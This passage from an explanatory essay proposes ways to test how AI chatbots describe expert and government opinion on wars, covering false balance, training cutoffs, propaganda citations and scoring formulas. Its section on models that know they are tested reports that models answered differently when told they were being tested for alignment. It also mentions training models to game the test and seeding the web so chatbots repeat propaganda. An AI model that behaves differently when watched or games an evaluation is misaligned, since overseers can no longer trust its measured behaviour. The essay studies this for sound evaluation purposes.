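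The arguments are real, but the division of opinion is from June. In a hypothetical group of 20 lawyers, 13 thought the June attack unlawful and seven thought it lawful or arguably so, while 18 thought the February attack unlawful and two did not. A model that reports a 13 to 7 split for February creates false balance, even though its figures are correct for June, because it makes opinion look much more divided than it was.

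The mistake can also happen in reverse. A model trained on 2026 articles about a "broad consensus" might apply that phrase to the June 2025 attack and present a false consensus by leaving out Schmitt, Cohen and Shany.

A government's position on one attack is also an unreliable guide to its position on a later one. Cohen and Shany reported in June 2025 that France and Germany had reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. In 2026 France criticised the legality of the second attack and Germany's chancellor declined to judge it.

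Even a scholar's later account of his own view can mislead. The February article said that Schmitt and Bridgeman had argued that the legal justifications for the June strikes were unconvincing, but Schmitt's article of 16 June left the question more open. If a user asks what Schmitt thought at the time, the June article is the better source.

### "I don't know" is not "experts disagree"

The model with the December 2025 cutoff could have answered honestly: "My information ends in December 2025, so I don't know how lawyers have reacted to these strikes. Most who commented on the June 2025 strikes criticized them, though some defended them."

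That answer makes clear that the model lacks recent information. "Lawyers are divided" is a claim about lawyers that needs evidence. If the model says this only because it lacks recent information, the user will come away with an unsupported belief about the legal profession.

A model that can search may still find very little on the first day of a war. It should then say that few lawyers have commented, because two early articles with opposite conclusions don't show that the profession is split.

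Experts can agree that the facts are uncertain. If ten weapons experts examine photographs of a crater and all say the evidence is too poor to identify the weapon, a model that reports "experts are divided over who was responsible" misrepresents their shared uncertainty as disagreement.

### What search repairs

Web search can work well as a remedy for an old training cutoff. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The stories all first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery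 that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the question.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found more problems. From February 2026, its staff asked chatbots about circulating claims just before publishing each fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months. During the war with Iran, for instance, Grok misidentified a clip of a fire near Glasgow's main railway station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing the new fact check, but others kept repeating the error. Because Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, its questions were probably harder than most users' questions.

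In a separate test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were correct, but some changed from day to day, so a single test could easily miss a chatbot's errors. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026) reports that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was current or out of date.

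The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest study of AI answers about news in October 2025, with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries working in 14 languages. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. The study doesn't appear to have been repeated in 2026, and the later tests by Full Fact and NPR can't show whether those rates have fallen because they used different questions and standards.

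### What search brings in

Search also exposes a chatbot to whatever is available online. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that 18% of the chatbot answers about Ukraine in an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for openly manipulative ones. It was 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO, but no more than 10% for those about war crimes or refugees.

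Other organisations have since reported much higher figures. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, reported a figure of 57% in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026). In Forum AI's tests, ChatGPT alone reached 51%, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

| Study | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
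|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | Ukraine | Sources linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| FDD, March 2026 | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | "State-aligned" outlets, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Foreign policy | State-controlled outlets from any foreign country | 35% |

These figures don't show that the problem trebled and then shrank. FDD counted Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, as state-aligned, and found it cited in 52% of answers. If both percentages cover the same answers, only about 5% cited another state-aligned outlet but not Al Jazeera. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model.

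FDD's explanation for the pattern is more useful than its total. FDD cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles, while state media are usually free to read. A chatbot may therefore miss careful reports that it cannot open.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is deliberate. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suspected that Russian actors were flooding the web with false stories so that AI systems would pick them up, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

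*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published that October, disputed both the figure and the explanation. It objected that NewsGuard had used obscure questions, had not published them all and had counted some answers that identified the claims as disinformation. It blamed "data voids", or gaps in reputable coverage. In its own test, 34 answers cited Pravda sites. Of these, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 to the researchers' similarly narrow questions and none to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

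This is good evidence about where Pravda citations appear, but it doesn't rule out deliberate seeding. A propagandist would expect the most success on topics nobody else has written about, and the researchers accept that someone may create a void on purpose. They also asked only 13 questions, all in English, which is too few to settle the matter.

A July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos supports the seeding explanation somewhat more. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The models endorsed the group's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of a debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected the claims in 52%. Demos blames technical tricks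 that made the group's pages more visible to AI systems. But the claims were obscure (one was that Ukraine used soldiers' corpses in meat products), so a data void could also have contributed. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of ChatGPT, and Mistral objected that Demos had tested a raw model without the safeguards in its product.

In the first hours of a war, almost every question about it falls into a data void, where little reliable information is online. The attacking government's announcement may be the only detailed account, and a chatbot that relies on it can present one side's legal case as the general view. Waiting helps because reporters and lawyers soon publish their own accounts, though it doesn't help with obscure rumours that they never cover.

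### Dating a test

A fair test of a model's answers about a live war has to give each question an **as-of date**, the date for which the answer is meant to be true. "What do international lawyers think of the strikes on Iran?" could refer to either attack. A tester who instead asks "As of 10 March 2026, what had international lawyers published about the legality of the 28 February strikes?" specifies which attack is meant and can check the answer against what lawyers had published by then.

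The tester also needs a dated log of the evidence. A shortened one for the attacks on Iran might look like this.

| Date | Entry | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran, and Milanovic calls the attack almost certainly illegal. | Facts, scholars' views |
| 16 June 2025 | Schmitt calls the claim that it was lawful colorable but contestable. | Scholars' views |
| 17 and 27 June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, writes to the Security Council. | Governments' positions |
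| 21 February 2026 | Schmitt and two colleagues see no colorable argument for a new attack. | Scholars' views |
| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attack Iran. | Facts |
| 21 April 2026 | The United States sets out its legal case in a long memorandum. | Governments' positions |

Publication dates need checking. New York University's Reiss Center gives 21 February for the article by Schmitt and colleagues, but Just Security lists it under 28 February in its own collection. The earlier date is right, because Schmitt and colleagues discuss the attack as something that might still happen. A tester who used the later date could mistake a warning about the strikes for a reaction to them.

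The American memorandum, which Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, appeared more than seven weeks after the attack. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later argued that the attack should be judged by the UN Charter, not by reasons given after the fighting began (Hindustan Times, *Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accuses US and Israel*, 2026). Testers only need to log when each government gave its reasons, so that nobody marks a March answer wrong for leaving out an April document. They don't need to decide whether Araghchi is right.

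Testers should score models separately with search on and off. With search off, questions about events well before the cutoff show whether a model describes opinion accurately, and questions about later events show whether its answers acknowledge gaps in its information. With search on, testers should save the pages the chatbot used and repeat the questions over several days. A combined score could hide errors from training in a model that answers correctly only when its search succeeds.

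A model without search deserves credit for an answer that gives the date of its information, describes opinion correctly for that date and says what may have changed since. "As of December 2025, the ICJ had not ruled on Myanmar, but a judgment may have followed" is a good answer even after the judgment. "The situation is evolving" deserves no credit, because a model could add it to any answer. A chatbot with search should get less credit for an out-of-date answer, since it could have checked.

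When a court rules, the tester should retire the questions the ruling answers. "Has the ICJ decided whether Myanmar committed genocide?" needed replacing on the day of the judgment, though a version that asks about the position in May 2026 is still usable. It is also sensible to leave out answers collected in the first few days after a ruling, when a wrong answer may only mean that search results don't yet include it.

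A court ruling is a reason to remove a question from the test only if the ruling decides that question. For example, the question about the legality of Russia's invasion should stay in the test even after the ICJ's judgment in Ukraine's genocide case, because that case does not decide it.

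## How to score a description of disagreement

A tester with a dated question and a dated log of the evidence knows what a good answer contains, but still needs a way to measure how wrong other answers are. Suppose a user asks how UN members voted on Ukraine in February 2026. One model writes that states were "evenly split" and another that "virtually every state agrees". Both are wrong, and a useful score would show the size and direction of each error.

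This method is a proposal, because although the tools for it exist, nobody appears to have combined them for a war. The tester settles on a question, records what share of the group holds each view, converts the model's description into shares, and measures the difference between the two sets of shares.

Counting hedges would be simpler, but it can catch an overconfident tone and not an inaccurate account of how opinion is divided. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which checks whether more than 33% of a model's claims on contested topics have no hedging words. On such a test, the accurate claim "It appears that 107 states may have voted in favour" would count as hedged, and the false claim "The world is evenly split over Ukraine" would count as unhedged, but neither result depends on how states actually voted.

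### Fixing the question and the record

Before reading any answers, the tester writes down a proposition, a group and an as-of date. In the worked example, the proposition is the resolution "Support for lasting peace in Ukraine", the group is the UN's 193 members, and the date is 24 February 2026, when the General Assembly voted. The **reference distribution**, the best available record of how the group divides, is 107 members in favour (55.4%), 12 against (6.2%) and 74 that did neither (38.3%). Of those 74, 51 abstained and 23 did not vote. The **lead**, the share in favour minus the share against, is 0.49.

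When a division has been estimated rather than counted exactly in a recorded vote, scoring a description of it requires a range of acceptable figures. *Stochastic lies*, a peer-reviewed audit of three chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000 for the disputed number of Russian soldiers killed by August 2023. The chatbots' answers ran from 34,000 to 300,000. The accepted range came from Western media and Ukrainian officials, so a critic could fairly ask whether other sources would have widened it.

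The same idea works for opinion. Suppose the evidence suggests that between 75% and 95% of the lawyers who have written about an attack consider it unlawful, and that the rest consider it lawful (the figures are invented). The majority's lead is then between 0.50 and 0.90. Describing these lawyers as "evenly split" implies a lead of zero, which is too low for any value in that range. "Nine in ten" implies a lead of 0.80, which could be up to 0.10 too low or up to 0.30 too high. The tester should record an error only when the implied lead falls outside the range.

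If several experts estimate the division separately, a model can also be scored by whether it differs from them more than they differ from one another. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values behind models' medical recommendations with those of 25 physicians. It measured how far each physician was from the rest of the panel and found that most of the models were no further away. Similarly, if five lawyers' estimates of how their colleagues divide typically differ from the pooled estimate by 0.15, a model that differs from it by 0.12 has done as well as the lawyers.

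A tester should not fill gaps in the record by having models play the missing governments. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, with a model in place of each participant, starting from that person's original answer. The model groups reached full consensus far more often than the human groups had, by about 34 to 44 percentage points in the closest comparisons. Models simulating the General Assembly might well overstate agreement in the same way.

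### What share is "most"?

Many answers contain no numbers, so the tester has to decide what proportions their words imply. Experiments on quantity words can partly guide that decision. Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024), in *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, showed 71 English speakers sentences such as "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda", followed by a percentage, and asked whether the sentence was true. The nonsense words kept people from relying on their knowledge of the world. The average threshold for judging a sentence true was 52.9% for "most", 50.1% for "more than half" and 43.9% for "many", but the threshold for "many" ranged from 22% in one group of readers to 54% in another.

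These figures are thresholds, not typical values. A reader who accepts "most" at 53% may still picture 70% when reading the word in an article. The thresholds also aren't very firm. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers that 63 people gave in two sessions about two weeks apart. People's thresholds shifted a little between sessions, although each person kept the words in the same order. The threshold for "most" was near 50% under the new statistical model, but about 65% in an earlier analysis.

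A range is therefore safer than a single number, and it should be wider for some words than for others. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023), 25 people gave percentages for such words, and their answers covered a wider range for "few", "some" and "most" than for "no" and "all". The scoring ranges suggested in the last column of the table are judgements based on these studies and on *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers*, in which 108 people rated how well such words fitted different proportions.

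| Wording | What readers accept | Range to use |
|---|---|---|
| "Few" | Ratings are highest below 25% | 1–25% |
| "Many" | True above about 44% on average, with large differences between readers | 20–90% |
| "Evenly split" | Not tested directly, but ratings for "half" peak at about 50% | 45–55% on each side |
| "Most" | True above about 53% on average | 51–90% |
| "Almost all", "virtually every" | Ratings for "almost all" climb steeply above 75% | 80–99% |

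The ranges may not apply in other languages. In the cross-linguistic study, English speakers accepted "some" for proportions up to about 80%, while French, German and Slovenian speakers accepted the nearest equivalents only below 50%. "Some states objected" could therefore suggest more objectors than its literal German translation does.

Neither Ramotowska and colleagues nor the cross-linguistic study tested "divided" or "widely condemned", which are probably more common in answers about war. The tester needs a small study of these terms. Participants could read the sentence "Governments were divided over the resolution" and estimate how many of 193 governments supported it, opposed it or did neither.

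The instructions for that study matter, because readers can understand a phrase without believing it. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, showed American adults a mock news page with an advertisement about climate scientists. People who read that "an overwhelming majority" of these scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening later estimated the share at 62% on average, no higher than the 63% estimated by people who had seen an advertisement for a mobile phone. People who read the figure 97.5% instead gave an average estimate of 78%.

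The 62% figure doesn't show what readers took "an overwhelming majority" to mean, because some may have understood the phrase but doubted it or paid it little attention. The group that saw the exact figure also guessed almost 20 points too low, so a tester who scored answers by readers' beliefs would wrongly mark an accurate answer as false balance.

A tester can ask readers which division they think the writer was describing, to find out what an answer means. The tester can also measure the answer's effect by asking readers what they now believe and comparing them with a group that read the exact tally. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that a short statement of the consensus substantially reduced misperceptions among its 10,527 participants, which suggests that this second measurement is worth making outside the United States too.

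The study of readers can't be too small, because their beliefs vary a lot. In the experiment by Myers and colleagues, estimates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, a tester would need about 100 readers in each group to reliably detect a difference of 10 points.

A model could do the conversion more cheaply than people, but someone has to check its conversions against theirs. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models chose quantity words. The middle half of people's uses of "many" spanned 30 points, against 20 for the models. One model also favoured different words in Greek and Catalan, which people did not do. A model that converts "many" to too narrow a range would make vague answers look more precise than they are.

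### Measuring the distance and its direction

Once the tester has two sets of shares, the simplest way to compare them is **total variation**. Take the difference between the two shares in each category, ignore the minus signs, add the differences and halve the total. If the reference shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the answer implies q₁, q₂ and q₃, then:

Total variation = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃|)

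The result is the smallest share of the group that would have to change category to make the two match. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common.

"Evenly split" can be read as 50% in favour, 50% against and nobody in between. Those shares differ from the February 2026 vote by 0.054, 0.438 and 0.383. The differences add up to 0.876, and half of that is 0.44, which means about 85 governments would have had to act differently for the description to be true.

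"Virtually every state agrees", read as 95% in favour and 5% against, is 0.40 away. The two distances are almost equal but the errors are opposite, so the tester also needs the **signed error**, which is the answer's implied lead minus the reference lead. "Evenly split" implies a lead of 0, so its signed error is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49, which is false balance. "Virtually every state" implies a lead of 0.90, so its signed error is 0.90 − 0.49 = +0.41, which is false consensus.

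| Answer | For / against / neither | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "States were evenly split." | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.44 | 0.58 | −0.49 |
| "Virtually every state agrees." | 95 / 5 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.41 |
| "Three-quarters were for it and a quarter against." | 75 / 25 / 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| "107 were for it, 12 against, and 74 did neither." | 55 / 6 / 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

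The signed error isn't enough by itself, because it can miss errors that total variation detects. The "three-quarters" answer, for example, gets the lead almost exactly right but quadruples the opposition and leaves out every government that abstained or stayed away.

**Jensen–Shannon distance** is a common alternative. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, m, which is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

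Jensen–Shannon distance = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

The symbol Σ means to add up over all the categories, and a share of zero adds nothing to the sum it belongs to. This distance also runs from 0 to 1. It is more sensitive to answers that leave a large category empty or inflate a very small one, so "evenly split" scores worse on it. Chandak and colleagues used the same quantity without the square root. For votes, total variation is probably the better headline number because a sceptical reader can check it with a calculator. If the two measures rank a set of models differently, the tester should publish both.

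The single readings of 50% and 95% could be wrong, but the direction of each error stays the same across the range of readings for each phrase. "Evenly split" gives signed errors from −0.59 to −0.39, and "virtually every" gives errors from about +0.11 to +0.50. "Most states supported it" could mean 51% for and 49% against, or 90% for and nobody against, so its signed error could be anything from −0.47 to +0.41. The sentence is true but very vague, and the tester shouldn't count it as false balance or false consensus.

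A negative error means false balance only if the larger side supports the proposition. For a proposition that most governments reject, such as "the invasion was lawful", the tester has to reverse the sign. In the February 2026 example, an error below −0.49 means that the model has put the majority on the wrong side, which is worse than false balance and should be labelled separately.

Some answers don't describe opinion. For example, "No, the International Court of Justice has not ruled" is a complete reply to a question about the Court. For such answers, the tester should leave the division score blank, because a zero would count as a perfect match.

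### Answers that state a number

An answer that gives a tally can be scored without a dictionary, but small omissions still affect the score. If a model reports 107 votes to 12 with 51 abstentions but omits the 23 absent members, a reader may calculate the shares out of 170 instead of 193. The answer's distance from the actual vote is then 0.08, and its signed error is +0.07.

When a model gives a probability or a percentage, the tester can use the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Imagine picking one UN member at random and asking the model how likely it is to have voted for the resolution. If the model states a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the member voted in favour and p² when it did not. Let s be the true share in favour. The average penalty over all 193 members is:

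s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, and (p − s)² is zero when p equals s, so the best strategy is to report the true share. If the model assigns probabilities to several possible shares, its best strategy is to report their probability-weighted average. Under a **proper scoring rule** such as this one, a forecaster can't expect a better score from reporting something other than their actual belief.

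Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that honestly reported 55% for the February vote would have an average penalty of 0.49, while one that reported 100% would have a penalty of only 0.45. Training a model on that rule would reward it for inventing unanimity. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, the average penalty is 0.247 for the honest report and 0.366 for a report of 90%.

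The Brier score penalizes small errors only slightly, since a model that reported 50% would score 0.250, hardly more than the honest model. It is therefore most useful over many questions, where the tester can also split it into reliability and resolution. *Reliability* measures how far stated probabilities are from how often things turn out true (lower is better). *Resolution* measures how well the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones (higher is better). *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.33 for the model Qwen3 over 6,000 cases, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Reliability added 0.11 to the score and resolution subtracted only 0.025, so the score was poor mostly because the model's probabilities didn't match the outcomes.

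Some tests have models choose a label instead. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) offers four, from "very high" to "low" confidence, and uses the ranked probability score, which suits ordered answers because it penalises a model more the further its choice is from the right label. But the labels combine strength of evidence with agreement, so "very high" means both strong evidence and high consensus. For a war, one can change without the other. The evidence that Russia invaded Ukraine was as strong in February 2026 as in March 2022, although fewer governments voted for the 2026 resolution than for the 2022 one.

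### How the wrong reference produces a wrong score

The scores are only as accurate as the reference, and the choice of denominator alone can reverse a judgement. If the tester drops the 74 members that voted neither for nor against, the vote becomes 90% to 10%. "Evenly split" is then 0.40 away, with a signed error of −0.80. "Virtually every state agrees" is only 0.05 away, with a signed error of +0.10, so it changes from a clear case of false consensus to a slight exaggeration.

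Shao's human groups show the same effect outside politics. About a fifth of participants never posted a message, and the share of groups scored as reaching full consensus ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on the definition.

The tester should choose the denominator that matches the model's wording. "Virtually every state" refers to all 193 members. "Nine in ten of the states that took a side" refers only to the 119 that did and is correct, though the tester can still note that it leaves out more than a third of the membership.

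A more serious mistake is to treat a vote on one question as evidence of a government's view on another. The February 2026 resolution set out terms for peace. According to the United Nations, the American delegate abstained but welcomed the resolution's call for a ceasefire, so her abstention can't show what her government thought about the legality of the invasion.

Suppose a user asks how governments regarded the legality of the invasion, and a model correctly reports the March 2022 vote, in which 141 states deplored it as a violation of the Charter, 5 voted against and 47 abstained or did not vote. This answer is 0.18 away from the February 2026 reference, with a signed error of +0.21, so a tester using that reference would mark an accurate answer as false consensus. The March 2022 vote is a better reference for legality, and carefully coded government statements about the law would be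 better still.

### Four scores, not one

Besides the model's description of how opinion divides, the tester should score whether the model attributes views to the right people and how well it presents each side's case. The tester should also record any verdict the model gives.

**Attribution** is the easiest to score. A model could give the February tally correctly but say that China voted against the resolution and the United States voted for it, when both abstained. If the model names ten governments and gives the correct position for eight, it scores 0.80. The tester should also report the number of governments named, since one correct answer is weak evidence of accuracy.

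**Quality of argument** needs raters who know the law. A rater who thinks that self-defence begins only when an attack does may find any argument for an earlier strike weak, however well the model presents it. Raters should therefore come from opposed legal schools, both restrictivist and expansionist. Each rater scores both cases, but the scores raters give their own side's case are the most informative, because they can best judge whether the model has left out their strongest point.

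Suppose restrictivists give the model's case against a strike 9 out of 10 and its case for the strike 3, while expansionists give the two cases 5 and 8. The pooled averages are 7 and 5.5, which makes the model's defence of the strike look weak even though each side scored its own case highly. The defence's lower average mostly reflects the restrictivists' low opinion of it.

A **verdict** should not be scored. Some people want models to state clear findings and others want them to hold back, so a score would build one of those views into the test. The tester can record whether the model gave a verdict, whether the user had asked for one, and whether the model presented it as its own judgement. Repeating the question with the countries' names swapped would show whether the verdict depends on what each country did or on which country did it.

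The scores are better kept separate than averaged into a single grade. The table shows scores for two invented answers on division (1 minus total variation), attribution and argument.

| | Division | Attribution | Argument | Simple average | Average with division counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloquent answer that calls states "evenly split" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Plain answer that gives the tally | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

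The eloquent answer wins if the scores are simply averaged, but loses if the score for division counts double. No fact about Ukraine determines the right weights, so whoever sets them decides which answer wins. Requiring a minimum on each score is more honest, because good writing then can't make up for a false account of who agrees.

Averages also hide failures in real tests. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) splits legal reasoning into steps such as identifying the issue and applying the rule. Overall accuracy ranged from 34% to 58%, but accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 2.5% to 77%. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, a Llama model faced five turns of growing scepticism about climate science. Its average assertiveness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54 on a scale of 0 to 3, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections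 of myths strengthened by 0.50.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A test with thousands of answers will probably use a model as the judge. Kryshtal ran his judge five times on the same 90 conversations and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81, which is strong by convention.

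But the five runs came from the same model. A judge that always converts "divided" into 50–50 would have an alpha of 1 even if every human reader took the word to mean 60–30. Kryshtal acknowledges that his judge may share blind spots with the models it scored. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and Kryshtal used their assessments to calibrate the rubric. But the paper gives no figure for how closely the judge matched them.

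The tester can check the judge by planting answers whose correct score is already known. If 20 answers contain an exact tally and another 20 contain a tally with the sides reversed, a competent judge should find no error in the first group and a large one in the second. A human panel should also convert a random sample of the vaguer answers into shares, and the tester should publish how far the judge's shares differ from the panel's. Using judges from several companies also helps, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

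A scale can miss differences between answers even when the judge applies it correctly. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, a judge first scored answers from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the scientific consensus. Almost all the scores were at the ends of the scale, whatever the user had said, so the models seemed not to react. Only a count of phrases asserting a consensus showed that these had nearly tripled in Llama's answers. When another judge compared pairs of answers to the same question, it picked the one given to the sceptical user as more assertive 63.6% of the time.

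Shares avoid this problem as long as the judge uses the whole range. If it converts every answer into 0, 50 or 100, the tester effectively has a three-point scale. Comparing pairs of answers is a good check, because a reader who can't say whether "broad support" means 65% or 75% can often say which of two answers makes support sound broader.

### Asking more than once

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so one answer is a poor sample. *Stochastic lies* tested three chatbots on 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine, four times each, and found that variation in accuracy between runs could exceed 50%. The answers date from October 2023, and developers have since replaced those products, but Thais and colleagues report high variation between runs for much newer models.

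Four runs are too few to find an occasional fault. If a chatbot calls states "evenly split" in one answer out of ten, a tester who does four runs will miss the error about two times in three, while one who does 50 will almost certainly catch it. The tester should report how often each error occurs, not just the average. A chatbot that alternates between "evenly split" and "virtually every state agrees" misleads every user, yet its average signed error is −0.04.

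A threshold makes such a report easier to read. If ten governments switched from supporting the February resolution to opposing it, they would cause an error of about 0.10, so it seems reasonable to count a description with a smaller error as accurate. The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

Variation between runs also doesn't measure how much disagreement a model would report. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between two treatments in each of 50 medical cases, ten times per case. In 24 of the cases, neither treatment had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. The models still gave the same recommendation nearly every time, and their choices did not vary more where physicians were more divided. Similarly, a model that answers "unlawful" in all ten runs hasn't claimed that all lawyers agree, so a tester who wants to know how it would describe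 lawyers' views to a user has to ask it about those views.

### Models that know they are being tested

A model may answer a tester differently from an ordinary user. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader deciding whether to start a war. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which combined high or low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. It rated each scenario ten times under each of two conditions, for 12,800 ratings across all models. The conditions differed only by one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

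That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). Willingness fell in all 20 models, by 5.4 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 26.8 to almost zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 afterward, mainly because the chance of success affected those models less.

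The models in this study played a role and answered with a number, so the result doesn't show that models describe opinion differently under test. A model has less room to adjust a UN tally than a leader's willingness to fight. But it has plenty of room to use phrases such as "the world is divided", and it might use them more often if it takes "alignment" as a cue to be cautious. Chupilkin also notes that he can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values".

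He proposes treating the announcement as part of the experiment. A tester could ask each question in three ways, once as an ordinary user would, once with a sentence announcing a test of accuracy, and once with a sentence announcing a test of alignment. Six questions with 50 runs of each version would give 900 answers per model. If the signed errors are the same in all three versions, the announcement probably doesn't matter for this task. If they differ, the ordinary version better reflects what users see, and the tester should report the gap.

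Developers can also adapt to a test once they know how it works. A model trained to add the official tally to every answer about the UN would score higher, and most of the improvement would be deserved. But an answer can give the right count and then spend four paragraphs describing an evenly divided world. Koehler's participants underestimated agreement even when they had the exact figures, so a judge that checks only for numbers would pass an answer that still misleads people. To catch such answers, testers have to show them in full to human readers and compare those readers' beliefs afterwards with the beliefs of people who saw only the tally.
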